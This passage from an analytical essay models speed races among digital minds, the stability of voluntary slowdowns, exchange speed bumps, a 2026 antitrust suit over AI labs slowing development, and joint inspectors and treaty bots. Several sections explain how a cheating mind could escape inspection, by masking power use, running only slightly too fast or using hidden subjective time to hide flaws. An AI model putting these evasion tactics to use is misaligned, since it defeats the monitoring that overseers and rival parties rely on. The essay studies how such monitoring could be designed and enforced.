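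| Speedup factor | Time to finish | Loss from waiting | Extra hardware cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 days | $288 | $0 | $288 |
| 10 | 10 hours | $29 | $10 | $39 |
| 100 | 1 hour | $3 | $20 | $23 |
| 1,000 | 6 minutes | $0.29 | $30 | $30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4 seconds | under a cent | $60 | $60 |

The total is lowest at about s = 66, where one more unit of speed costs as much as it saves. If the extra hardware cost were a tenth as large, the best speed would be ten times as high. These figures are only an example, but the loss from waiting is always inversely proportional to speed, so a thousandfold speed-up removes 99.9 per cent of it. After that, even a tiny extra hardware cost outweighs the savings from more speed.

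The premium is much larger above the top cheap speed. Doubling the frequency of ordinary chips from its cheapest level adds about 67 per cent to the cost of each operation, or $1,333 on this job. If the top cheap speed were 1,000, doubling it would finish the job three minutes sooner, which is worth $1,333 only if an hour's delay costs the owner about $27,000.

### Two rivals and a million-dollar prize

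In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a model of contests in which everyone pays and one party wins. Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, sets out the model and its solution. Suppose two minds compete for $1,000,000, each unit of speed costs $100, and a mind's chance of winning equals its share of their combined speed. At $20 per subjective hour, $100 per unit of speed would pay for a contest lasting five calendar hours. The first mind's expected profit is

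1,000,000 × s₁/(s₁ + s₂) − 100s₁

One more unit of speed stops paying when

1,000,000 × s₂/(s₁ + s₂)² = 100

The rivals are identical, so they choose the same speed, s. The left side becomes 1,000,000/(4s), which gives s = 2,500. Each rival wins half the time and spends $250,000, so together they spend half the $1,000,000 prize.

If both ran at s = 25, they would have the same odds and spend only $5,000 between them. But if one stays at 25, the other does best at 475, where it wins 95 per cent of the time. The first would then do best at about 1,704, and the other would respond with 2,424. After one more round, both are within one unit of 2,500.

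With n identical rivals, a prize V and a cost c per unit of speed, each chooses

s = (n − 1)V / n²c

The table shows what happens when one feature of the two-rival contest changes.

| Change | Each rival's speed | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500 | $500,000 |
| Prize doubles | 5,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Speed costs $10 a unit instead of $100 | 25,000 | $500,000 |
| Ten rivals instead of two | 900 | $900,000 |
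| Cost rises with the square of speed | 1,768 | $250,000 |
| Odds depend on the square of speed | 5,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The faster mind always wins | Anything from 0 to 10,000 | $1,000,000 on average |

Cheaper hardware doesn't reduce the rivals' spending, because they use the savings to buy more speed. They do spend less when cost rises more steeply with speed. In the row where cost rises with the square of speed, s = 2,500 still costs $250,000, but each further unit costs more than the last, and the rivals spend a quarter of the prize instead of half. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) gives the general formula for this effect. It also shows that the effect disappears when contestants spend money to prove how good they are, because everyone adjusts their spending to stay distinguishable from weaker contestants. If fast thought became a mark of status, as Hanson expects,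 steeper costs might not reduce the share of the gains that minds waste on it.

The outcome also depends on how reliably the faster side wins. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) shows that rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth once the odds depend on the square of their spending or any higher power. If the biggest spender always wins, no single speed is best, since a rival could beat it by running slightly faster. In *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, Hillman and Samet (1987) prove that each of two rivals should then pick its spending at random, with every amount from zero to the full value of the prize equally likely, so even identical minds would run at different speeds.

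Some rivals would not enter. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) shows that if two of three rivals pay $100 per unit of speed, the third stays out when it would have to pay more than $200 per unit. That rival would do better to look for work where speed matters less, much as most of the Swedish trading firms made money without trying to be fastest.

### Why selection can push speed higher

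These solutions assume that each rival wants as much profit as possible. Competitive selection instead favours whoever does better than the others, and a mind can sometimes do that by hurting itself a little and its rival a lot. If one mind raises its speed from 2,500 to 3,000 while the other's speed stays the same, its own expected profit falls by about $4,500 and its rival's falls by about $45,500. The faster mind's share of the pair's resources therefore goes up.

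Leininger calculates where this process ends. A level of spending is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone adopts it, nobody can get ahead of the others by spending a different amount. In Tullock's basic contest that level is V/n each, so the two minds run at s = 5,000 and together spend as much as the prize is worth. In *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003) found that total spending at the stable level can exceed the prize when the odds favour the bigger spender more strongly than in the basic contest.

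Self-interest alone leads to the same speed of 5,000 if the winner takes the prize from the loser. A mind that could either gain or lose $1,000,000 has $2,000,000 at stake, so it pays for twice as much speed. Fights over territory or existing customers look more like this than patent races do.

The extra pressure from selection is strong only when there are few rivals. With ten rivals, the stable speed under selection is 1,000, compared with 900 for rivals that maximise profit. Rivals that use up the whole prize competing also gain no resources relative to minds outside the contest, whose resources keep growing. Two factions that already held nearly everything would have the most reason to worry about this pressure.

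### Hanson's seven factors

Most minds would probably spend little of their time in contests like these. On his blog, Hanson lists seven factors that would determine how much speed ems want.

| Factor | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Controlling a body or machine | Matches the mind to the quickest natural movements of the machine |
| Talking often to the same colleagues | Draws minds towards common speeds |
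| Distance from those colleagues | Lowers speed, so that signal delays stay unnoticeable |
| Long projects and races against rival projects | Raises speed |
| Important negotiations and arguments | Raises speed, especially for leaders |
| Tasks that need close coordination | Raises speed, so that one mind can do several of them |
| Sleep and leisure | Raises speed off duty, so that workers return sooner |

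A mind gains from being faster than a rival only in races and arguments. The other factors would matter even without rivals, so most of the demand for speed that Hanson describes does not come from speed contests.

In *Variations*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects the first ems to run near human speed and most ems to move early on to a much faster common speed, within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed (250 to 4,000 times). Much slower ems would see their jobs change before their careers ended. If the economy doubles every month, an em at s = 1,000 has 83 subjective years between doublings, while one at s = 100 has eight. Much faster ems could not easily meet across a city, because the 15 kilometres that Hanson allows between colleagues at s = 1,000 shrink to less than four at s = 4,000.

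Both limits depend on his other forecasts. He expects typical speeds to decline slowly as cities spread out and signals take longer to cross them. If a city doubles in width, the highest speed at which all its residents can easily meet falls by half. The lower limit depends on economic growth. If the economy doubled once a year instead of once a month, an em at s = 83 would have 83 subjective years between doublings, the same as an em at s = 1,000 has with monthly doubling, so there would be much less reason to run at 1,000.

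### The objection from cheap speed

Hanson's talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012) described a firm of 341 employees with one boss for every four people. A single emulated mind running 21 times faster than the others could replace the top 21 managers, which would remove the need for meetings among them. The remaining 64 managers and 256 workers would run at the ordinary speed.

A commenter on LessWrong argued that if cost is proportional to speed up to a millionfold, everyone except physical workers should want to run near the top of that range. A firm with 321 minds could instead employ 16 workers, four managers and one boss, all running 16 times faster, and get about the same work done in the same time. It would also need much less memory, because it would store only 21 minds.

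Hanson answered that fast ems have to be close together to talk naturally, which requires paying for prime real estate, so they would not want to run faster than their work with others requires. The commenter objected that even a fast em in a cheap location would have plenty of people to talk to, and could slow down for the occasional distant conversation. Slower ems, the commenter added, would also gain experience less quickly and fall behind. Hanson replied that each task involves particular people, whom an em can't replace with its neighbours, and that most tasks have a time when they need to be done, "with only minor rewards for doing it much sooner".

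The memory argument is weak because memory is at most about a millionth of the total cost at human speed. Smaller teams also lose specialists. Another commenter gave the example of translating a book into 256 languages when each translator knows only one.

The rest of the disagreement depends on how fast the minds already are. In the example of the $2,000 job, going from s = 1 to s = 16 saves $270 in waiting, or more than 13 per cent of the hardware bill. That would pay for a considerably better location, so the commenter is right about minds near human speed. Going from s = 1,000 to s = 1,000,000 saves 29 cents. Hanson's answer holds for minds that are already at s = 1,000, because a rent increase of one part in 7,000 would cancel the gain. The talk gives only the boss's speed relative to that of his ordinary workers, so those workers may already run at about s = 1,000.

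In *Henson On Ems*, Hanson gives cost as another reason for restraint. Running a million times faster costs a million times as much, and ems might not be able to afford it. This would limit their speed at leisure more than at work, because a faster worker's income rises along with its costs, as long as it has enough work to fill its time.

### Work that suits slow minds

Slow minds have a clear advantage in jobs that pay by the calendar hour. Hanson gives the example of a supertanker, which responds so slowly that a slow mind can manage it. Keeping watch costs $20 an hour at s = 1 and $20,000 an hour at s = 1,000, but the faster mind can't make the ship turn any sooner. The fast mind could cover its costs by watching a thousand ships in turn. But Hanson expects slow ems to do fewer tasks and do them better, and a captain who knows one ship well may be worth more to it than a thousandth of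 the time of a captain who has to remember them all. He guesses that about a fifth of ems would do physical work. Ems that deal mainly with humans would also run near human speed.

It is less certain that work that rewards quality favours slower thinking. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *System1-Arena*, tested AI models on decisions such as spotting phishing emails and choosing an agent's next action. The best single-pass models, which answer without writing out any reasoning, matched fast language models on simple decisions in about a quarter of the time. Jev, one of these models, was right 72.6 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, which reasons before answering, scored 81.1 per cent at about 70 times the cost of a fast language model. On long tasks, Gemma-4-31B, a large language model that also answered without writing out any reasoning, did best, completing 32.9 per cent. Four small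 models built for quick decisions completed at most 3.1 per cent, so size may have mattered more than slow thought on these tasks.

Careful models take longer because they do more thinking per decision, and better hardware would speed up that thinking too. Claude Opus 5.5's higher score is therefore evidence for long thought more than for a low s. Quality favours slower minds only where an owner must give up some quality for speed, as Kang and colleagues did by storing a model's weights less precisely. An owner can also have a fast model pass hard decisions to a slower one. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading systems built on language models, describes this design.

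Minds that own capital can run slowly because their investment income doesn't depend on their speed. A mind at s = 1 costs $480 a day to run. At a return of 2.3 per cent a day, it could live indefinitely on the income from about $21,000. At s = 1,000 it would need $21 million, and at s = 0.001 only $21. For this reason, Hanson suggests retiring ems at about a thousandth of their working speed.

Selection can favour owners who run slowly and reinvest their income. An owner with $1 million earns $23,000 a day, and would spend all of it by running at s = 48 without working. At s = 1 it would spend 2 per cent and reinvest the rest, so its share of resources would rise relative to the faster owner's. The faster owner keeps up only if its extra thinking earns at least what it costs. But a slow owner depends on others to respect its property, and at s = 0.001 it would experience a calendar year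 of political change in under nine subjective hours.

Scarce energy also favours running slowly, but mainly for minds that already have one processor for every simulated cell. Other minds can save power without slowing down. On reversible chips, a mind with one processor per cell uses a quarter of the power at half speed, so a fixed power supply could run four times as many minds and produce twice as much thinking in total. This advantage disappears if hardware is scarcer than energy, because slower circuits do less work for the same rent.

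### One speed or many

Competition would therefore probably produce a range of speeds. If watching ships paid better than writing software, more owners would run slow minds to do it, and the pay for watching ships would fall. Once a dollar of hardware earned the same in both jobs, selection would no longer favour either speed. Within each job, a mind that ran much too fast or too slow would still earn less than its competitors.

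Hanson expects the speeds to clump, with each common speed about eight times the next one down. If one clump were at 1,000, the clumps on either side would be near 125 and 8,000. He expects faster ems to be in city centres, where they can meet, although the very fastest would often be on the outskirts.

Competition could still push minds to the maximum speed in short bursts. Hanson says that two groups racing to finish a piece of software would run at the fastest possible speed, and the race would be over in an instant. In Tullock's basic contest, at $100 per unit of speed, a prize of $400 million would make both rivals want to run at s = 1,000,000. Many wars and some business takeovers have higher stakes than that. But each rival would need about ten million of today's chips for five hours, and the difficulty of getting them would probably keep both below that speed.

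The forecast of a spread depends on several assumptions, and some of them might not hold:

| Assumption | If it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Most income comes from work that does not depend on outrunning a rival | Speeds rise until the contests use up much of what they pay |
| Winners of speed contests can't seize other kinds of work | Fast minds could take over the slow jobs, and the spread would narrow |
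| Owners can move their hardware between kinds of work | Pay stays unequal, and minds at the best-paid speed keep gaining share |
| Cost stays nearly proportional to speed up to several thousand | Typical speeds are lower |
| The economy doubles about every month | Slower growth reduces the cost of waiting, and typical speeds fall |
| Colleagues are spread across large cities | Denser hardware lets faster minds meet, and typical speeds rise |
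| Machines and people remain slow | Fewer jobs suit slow minds |

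## How to test whether a voluntary slowdown would hold

Two rivals who race for a $1,000,000 prize spend half of it on speed, and each has the same chance of winning as if neither had raced. Both would gain from an agreement to stay slow, but each would gain more by breaking it while the other kept it. Neither has a selfish reason to keep its word if they compete only once, but if they expect to compete again, the future profits from restraint may be worth more than the gain from cheating once.

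### A slowdown as a repeated game

Suppose the two minds repeat this contest every round, with the same prize, odds and price of $100 per unit of speed, and agree to run at s = 1. Each then wins half the time and spends $100 a round, so it nets an average of $499,900 a round.

If one mind cheats, it does best at s = 99. It then wins 99 per cent of the time, spends $9,900 and expects a net gain of $980,100. Suppose the other mind finds out at the end of the round and never trusts it again. Both then race at s = 2,500, and each expects a net gain of $250,000 a round from then on.

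Let δ be what a dollar in the next round is worth now. Keeping the agreement for ever is worth 499,900/(1 − δ), while cheating is worth 980,100 + 250,000δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that restraint pays if

499,900 ≥ 980,100(1 − δ) + 250,000δ

δ ≥ 480,200/730,100, or about 0.66

For the agreement to hold, a dollar next round has to be worth at least about 66 cents now. In an economy that doubles every month, a dollar tomorrow is worth about 98 cents today, so two minds that compete daily would easily meet that condition. A dollar next month is worth only 50 cents, so minds that compete once a month would cheat even if their rivals caught them straight away. The agreement also fails if both know which round will be the last. Each would cheat in that round, so neither has anything to lose by cheating in the one before it, and so on back to the start.

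An agreement to slow down only a little is easier to keep, because a cheat gains less from outrunning a rival who is already fairly fast. The last two columns of the table show how much a dollar in the next round must be worth now for the agreement to hold.

| Agreed speed | Profit if both keep to it | Cheat's best speed | Cheat's profit | Cheating seen after one round | Cheating seen after ten rounds |
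|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $499,900 | 99 | $980,100 | 66 cents | 96 cents |
| 100 | $490,000 | 900 | $810,000 | 57 cents | 95 cents |
| 1,000 | $400,000 | 2,162 | $467,500 | 31 cents | 89 cents |

An agreement to stop at s = 1,000 would still save each mind $150,000 a round compared with racing, but it would do little for humans who want digital society to change at a pace they can follow.

### How long cheating stays hidden

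The requirement in the last column is much stricter because a mind that cheats undetected for ten rounds collects the higher profit ten times before the race begins. The condition becomes δ¹⁰ ≥ 0.66, which gives a minimum of 96 cents. In the economy that doubles every month, two minds competing daily would keep to s = 1 only if cheating were detected within about 18 days. If money earned 5 per cent a year, detection could take more than eight years and they would still keep to it.

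Even 18 days is probably too generous, because the calculation assumes that both minds start the race equally prepared. A mind that spends one unseen day at s = 1,000 gains nearly three subjective years. It could use them to design better hardware, prepare for the collapse of the agreement and work out how to hide for another day. If this preparation raises its expected payoff in the race from $250,000 to $400,000 a round, it must value a dollar next round at 83 cents or more now for the agreement to hold, even if the other mind discovers the cheating after one round. If the cheating mind expects more than $499,900 a round from the race, it will break the agreement however patient it is.

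If inspectors visited once a month, a mind at s = 1,000 could run for up to 83 subjective years between visits. To limit its hidden lead to one subjective week, they would have to catch it within ten minutes. At s = 1,000,000 they would have about 0.6 seconds, so the inspectors would have to be machines, probably fast ones.

A rival can also detect cheating from the results. An honest mind facing a cheat at s = 99 would probably lose ten rounds in a row, which happens about once in a thousand tries in a fair contest. A careful cheat would therefore run only slightly too fast. At s = 2, it wins two thirds of the time and expects about $666,500 a round. After 30 rounds it would typically have won 20, and an honest mind does at least that well by luck about one time in 20. If the rival waits 30 rounds before acting, a dollar next round must be worth 97 cents to deter this cheat, slightly more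 than if the rival waits ten rounds against a cheat at s = 99.

### What inspectors could measure

Power use, heat and hardware are unreliable signs of speed. One mind at s = 1,000 and a thousand copies at human speed both draw about 10 megawatts, give off the same heat and need the same number of chips. A faction that normally runs a thousand slow minds could pause 999 of them and give all the hardware to the last one without changing its electricity use.

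Meters and chip counts therefore measure the total amount of thinking at a site, and they can enforce a speed limit only if the agreement also limits that total. Even then, small violations would be hard to detect. The cheat at s = 99 needs about a megawatt and 990 chips for five hours, which the operator of a large data centre could easily pass off as ordinary work.

Inspectors might learn more from the links between machines. If a brain takes 200 steps a second, the processors running one mind at s = 1,000 have to exchange signals 200,000 times a second. Processors running separate minds exchange much less data. An agreement could require a five-millisecond delay in every link between machines. A mind spread over several machines that exchange signals at every step could then take at most 200 steps a second, which is human speed. Inspectors would still have to check that nobody had bypassed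 the delay or built a single machine powerful enough to run a fast mind on its own.

Watching how quickly a mind replies would not help much, because a fast mind can finish early and wait before answering.

### Other conditions to check

An analyst can check five things to judge whether a particular slowdown would last. The figures below come from the same contest, with an agreed speed of s = 1.

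| Condition | Restraint is easier when | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | There are few | With ten parties instead of two, a dollar next round must be worth 90 cents instead of 66 |
| Size of the prize | Prizes are all about the same size | In daily contests with monthly doubling, one prize 22 times the usual size is enough to make a party cheat |
| Visibility of speed | Cheating comes to light quickly | Ten unseen rounds raise the 66 cents to 96 |
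| Punishment | The other parties can speed up at once | In the same daily contests, two rounds of racing are enough to deter a cheat they catch after one round |
| Newcomers | Nobody can compete without joining | A newcomer facing two slow minds expects about $972,000 a round |

A large group is less stable because each member gets a small share of the prize by staying slow, while a cheat can still win nearly all of it. With ten members, staying slow is worth $99,900 a round to each, and cheating is worth $940,900.

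Raising every prize by the same amount hardly changes the result, since it also raises the value of future restraint. An unusually large prize is much more dangerous. The worst case is a prize that ends the game, because a faction that could use its lead to disarm its rival would not have to fear a response in the next round.

The threat to race forever is also hard to believe, because both minds would soon want to make peace. A short punishment is more believable and does less damage if someone raises a false alarm. But it has a serious weakness if the parties care about relative power. After one round of cheating, the cheat expects to be $970,200 ahead of its rival, and it keeps that lead because the race that follows costs both the same. Fear of that race deters parties that want wealth, but not a party that cares only about its share of the pair's resources. Competitive selection also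 depends on shares, so a slowdown is harder to maintain than the basic calculation suggests.

Newcomers are a problem even if every member is honest. The members could threaten to race against anyone who enters, but with three minds racing, each would still expect about $111,000 a round, so entering is profitable unless it costs more than that. Admitting the newcomer preserves the slowdown but reduces each member's profit to about $333,000, and a fourth mind then has a reason to enter.

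### Slowdowns on stock exchanges

Some stock exchanges deliberately slow trading. The best known is IEX, an American exchange that delays every order by 350 microseconds and is still growing. Fortune's *SEC Approves New National Stock Exchange To Rival NYSE, Nasdaq* (2016) reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved it in June 2016, when no other American exchange had such a "speed bump". The delay gives IEX time to update the prices of certain orders before a fast trader can take advantage of them. It does not change which trader's order arrives first, because every order waits equally long.

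Before IEX became an exchange, its market share was 1 to 1.5 per cent, according to *Speed Bump Wars Ahead?* (Flanagan, 2016). In the third quarter of 2026, according to IEX, it handled 4.3 per cent of all US share trading and 8.6 per cent of US share trading on exchanges. Its overall share grew by more than 70 per cent between 2024 and the first half of 2026. On 2 October 2026 it also opened an exchange for options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price, as the clearing house OCC (2026) confirmed.

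IEX avoids most of the problems that a slowdown of minds would face. Every order has to pass through its equipment, so it doesn't need to inspect or trust traders. Its delay doesn't slow anyone's thinking, and would seem like about a third of a second to a mind at s = 1,000. Traders keep their fast equipment for use on other exchanges, so IEX has reduced the advantage of speed on its own exchange without ending the race.

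A rival's attempt to copy the idea failed. NYSE American, a smaller exchange owned by the New York Stock Exchange's parent company, introduced a delay in mid-2017 and asked to remove it in November 2019, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE American LLC; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2019). NYSE compared the first half of 2017 with the period after the delay began. For stocks listed on NYSE American, the exchange's share of trading fell from 12.1 to 11.5 per cent, and the average gap between its buying and selling prices widened by 40 per cent. This is weak evidence about delays in general because the comparison has no control group. NYSE also thought that human market makers helped these stocks trade better, so the delay may not explain all of the decline.

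Other markets have used batches. In 2013 the currency platform EBS began collecting orders for a few thousandths of a second and releasing each batch in random order, so that a lead of a few microseconds no longer decided who traded. Taiwan's stock exchange had long matched orders in batches, most recently every few seconds, but switched to continuous trading in March 2020. It faced little local competition for trading in its listed shares, so losing customers to a faster exchange nearby was probably not the reason. Even a slowdown that no participant can break may end if the institution that runs it decides to end it.

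### Why exchanges keep the race going

If races for speed harm investors, a slower exchange ought to attract them. Budish, Lee and Shim (2019), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, ask why the large exchanges have not tried slowing down. Trading fees average only a hundredth of a cent per share for each side of a trade. Exchanges earn much more by selling speed, through faster data and space for traders' computers next to their own. The three largest American exchange groups earned between $675 million and $790 million this way in 2015, and the study's conservative estimate for 2022 is $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion.

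In the model, a single exchange that switched to trading in batches would win all the trading. Investors would get better prices there because nobody could profit from outdated prices, and the exchange could charge them for the improvement. But its competitors would copy it, and competition would then drive trading fees to zero. Since exchanges could no longer sell speed either, all of them would be worse off than they are now.

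The exchanges therefore face the same kind of repeated game as the two minds, except that here the agreed behaviour is to keep the race going and the "cheat" is the exchange that slows down. Budish and colleagues show that continuous trading can last if, for every exchange,

ρΠ ≤ R

Here Π is what a lone slow exchange would earn per period, R is what the exchange now earns per period from selling speed, and ρ is the fraction of all future value that falls before competitors copy the change. Suppose an exchange earns $100 million a year from selling speed and could earn $1 billion a year as the only slow exchange. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, it would need just over two years without imitators to make switching worthwhile. If competitors could copy the change within months, the exchange would stay fast.

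The record mostly fits this model, which needs no explicit agreement between exchanges. The Chicago Stock Exchange, which had very little speed revenue to lose, proposed a more thorough speed bump in 2017. The large exchanges opposed it, and the New York Stock Exchange's group bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018. IEX has lasted ten years without winning most of the market, but Budish and colleagues point out that its design prevents only some of the profitable races, so it does not test the prediction that a truly slow exchange would take over.

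Investors could in theory set up a slow exchange themselves, but they lose only about 0.005 per cent of the value of their trades to these races, which is too little for most of them to organise over. Those losses add up to about $100 billion in present value, and the few firms that share the proceeds have a strong reason to defend the current system.

Budish and colleagues think a small push from regulators would be enough. A regulator could bar imitators for perhaps one or two years, or make it cheaper to get approval for a new design. The stock exchange IEX had reportedly raised more than $100 million before its approval.

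A slowdown of digital minds would probably meet similar resistance from companies that sell faster computing. The two minds in the contest would gain by ending their race, but their hardware suppliers would lose nearly $500,000 in sales every round.

### The 2026 antitrust suit

The law may also prevent a private agreement to slow down. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies in a federal court in California, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition,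 which would reduce the value of a subscription. They hope to represent other paying subscribers nationwide.

The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing on restraint, but not to a company slowing down by itself. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. But companies may be unwilling to slow down alone. The complaint cites a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

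Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start work, according to ABC News (2026). As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the claim, and public statements of support may not amount to an agreement. The suit still shows that companies can face legal risk before they have agreed on any terms or begun to monitor one another.

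Slowing development delays the arrival of more capable systems, whereas slowing minds limits how many subjective years a system lives through in a calendar year. A company could stop training new models and still sell its existing ones at 14 times the standard speed. Or it could keep every mind at human speed and use a million copies to develop a successor. Slowing minds would also slow development when AI systems do the research, because some of that work has to happen in sequence.

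An agreement between sellers to limit the speed of their minds might be even easier to challenge in court, because customers already pay separately for speed. The companies could reply that some of this speed only helps customers beat one another, so all customers would save money if none of them could buy it. That argument would be convincing for stock traders racing each other, but much less so for a programmer waiting for an answer.

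A slowdown with a regulator's approval has done better in court. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, challenged the SEC's approval of IEX's options exchange. Markets Media's *Appeals Court Denies Citadel's Petition Against IEX Options* lists unfair discrimination and an undue burden on competition among the firm's arguments. A federal appeals court rejected all of them in May 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026) reports that the court found substantial evidence that races for speed harm the options market and that IEX's software targets the problem accurately. Unlike a private pact among competing AI companies, IEX had the advantages of setting rules for its own exchange and having a public agency review them.

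### Joint inspection and treaty bots

Digital minds may be able to keep agreements in ways that people and companies cannot. Shulman, who warned that competition between countries could defeat restraint, also proposed a way to police such agreements. Each side would contribute copies of minds it trusts to a joint inspection team. The team would run inside a program that protected it from tampering and whose code everyone could read. All the inspectors would see the same evidence, and each could independently alert the outside world to a violation. Their messages would be short and public, so that nobody could hide a coded message in them.

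A country would normally refuse to let a rival's inspectors see its secrets. Shulman would solve this by regularly returning the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so that they forgot what they had seen. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a similar inspector that would examine private computers, report whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories. But the inspectors would also forget the tricks that cheats had used, so a cheat could try the same trick again. Someone would have to add knowledge of those tricks to the saved state without including any secrets.

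Joint inspectors need access to all the hardware that could run a fast mind, including outsiders' hardware, and must be quick enough to catch a violation before the cheat has gained much. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would have to monitor privately owned computers, and they warn that cryptography might make some activities easier to hide.

They also discuss "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement. A treaty bot could apply terms that need judgement, such as whether a mind sped up for an emergency or to gain an advantage. For many uses it would have to be at least as intelligent as a human. Two rivals could build one together and make its workings clear to both, but this fails if one side can hide a flaw from the other. Alternatively, the less skilled side could design the bot and the more skilled side could check it, but only if the less skilled side can design one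 good enough for the job.

A difference in speed makes both methods riskier. A side running at s = 1,000 has a thousand times as much thinking time to hide or look for flaws as a side at human speed. It would therefore be safer for the parties to equalise their speeds before they start building the bot.

Treaty bots may be better at enforcing agreements than at bringing them about. Bostrom and Shulman note that parties can fail to agree because each threatens to walk away unless it gets better terms. Better coordination could also help the wrong group, for example by letting companies form a cartel that blocks the regulation needed to slow them down.

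Shulman suggests that joint inspection might take in more and more groups until it produced a single world authority. That authority could watch very closely, with as many as one trusted copy for each of the other residents. This would solve the problem of newcomers because nobody would be outside the agreement. Shulman recognises that it might also create a tyranny that nobody could remove.

Hanson doubts that coordination would reach that scale. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observes that teams and firms share values more closely than nations do, and nations more closely than the world. Parts of a large system become different as they adapt to their own circumstances, and finding and correcting the differences may take a lot of work. Even minds with identical values can coordinate badly. This is a strong objection to a world authority whose members all think alike, but two factions that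 want to limit their speed need far less agreement, because they only have to trust the same inspectors on the question of speed.

The money saved by ending a race could pay for those inspectors. Two minds that keep to s = 1 together save $499,800 a round. Running an inspector at s = 1,000 throughout a five-hour contest would cost $100,000, leaving each mind about $200,000 better off than if they had raced.

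That saving exists only where owners run minds fast to beat a rival. An owner who runs a mind at s = 66 to finish a $2,000 job sooner would lose about $265 by dropping to s = 1, and would not recover that money if other owners slowed down too. A rule that kept all minds at a human pace would therefore need stronger enforcement than one that applied only to speed contests, because it would have to stop owners from running minds at speeds they would choose even without competitors.

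A slowdown is still voluntary if inspectors only report what they find, because the parties decide whether to punish a cheat. It is no longer voluntary once a treaty bot can switch off hardware, even if everyone freely agreed to build the bot. A deposit also makes the slowdown involuntary. If each mind hands over $480,200 before a contest and loses it for cheating, a mind that inspectors are sure to catch gains nothing by cheating, even in the last round. But someone has to hold the money and be strong enough to refuse when the cheat demands it back.
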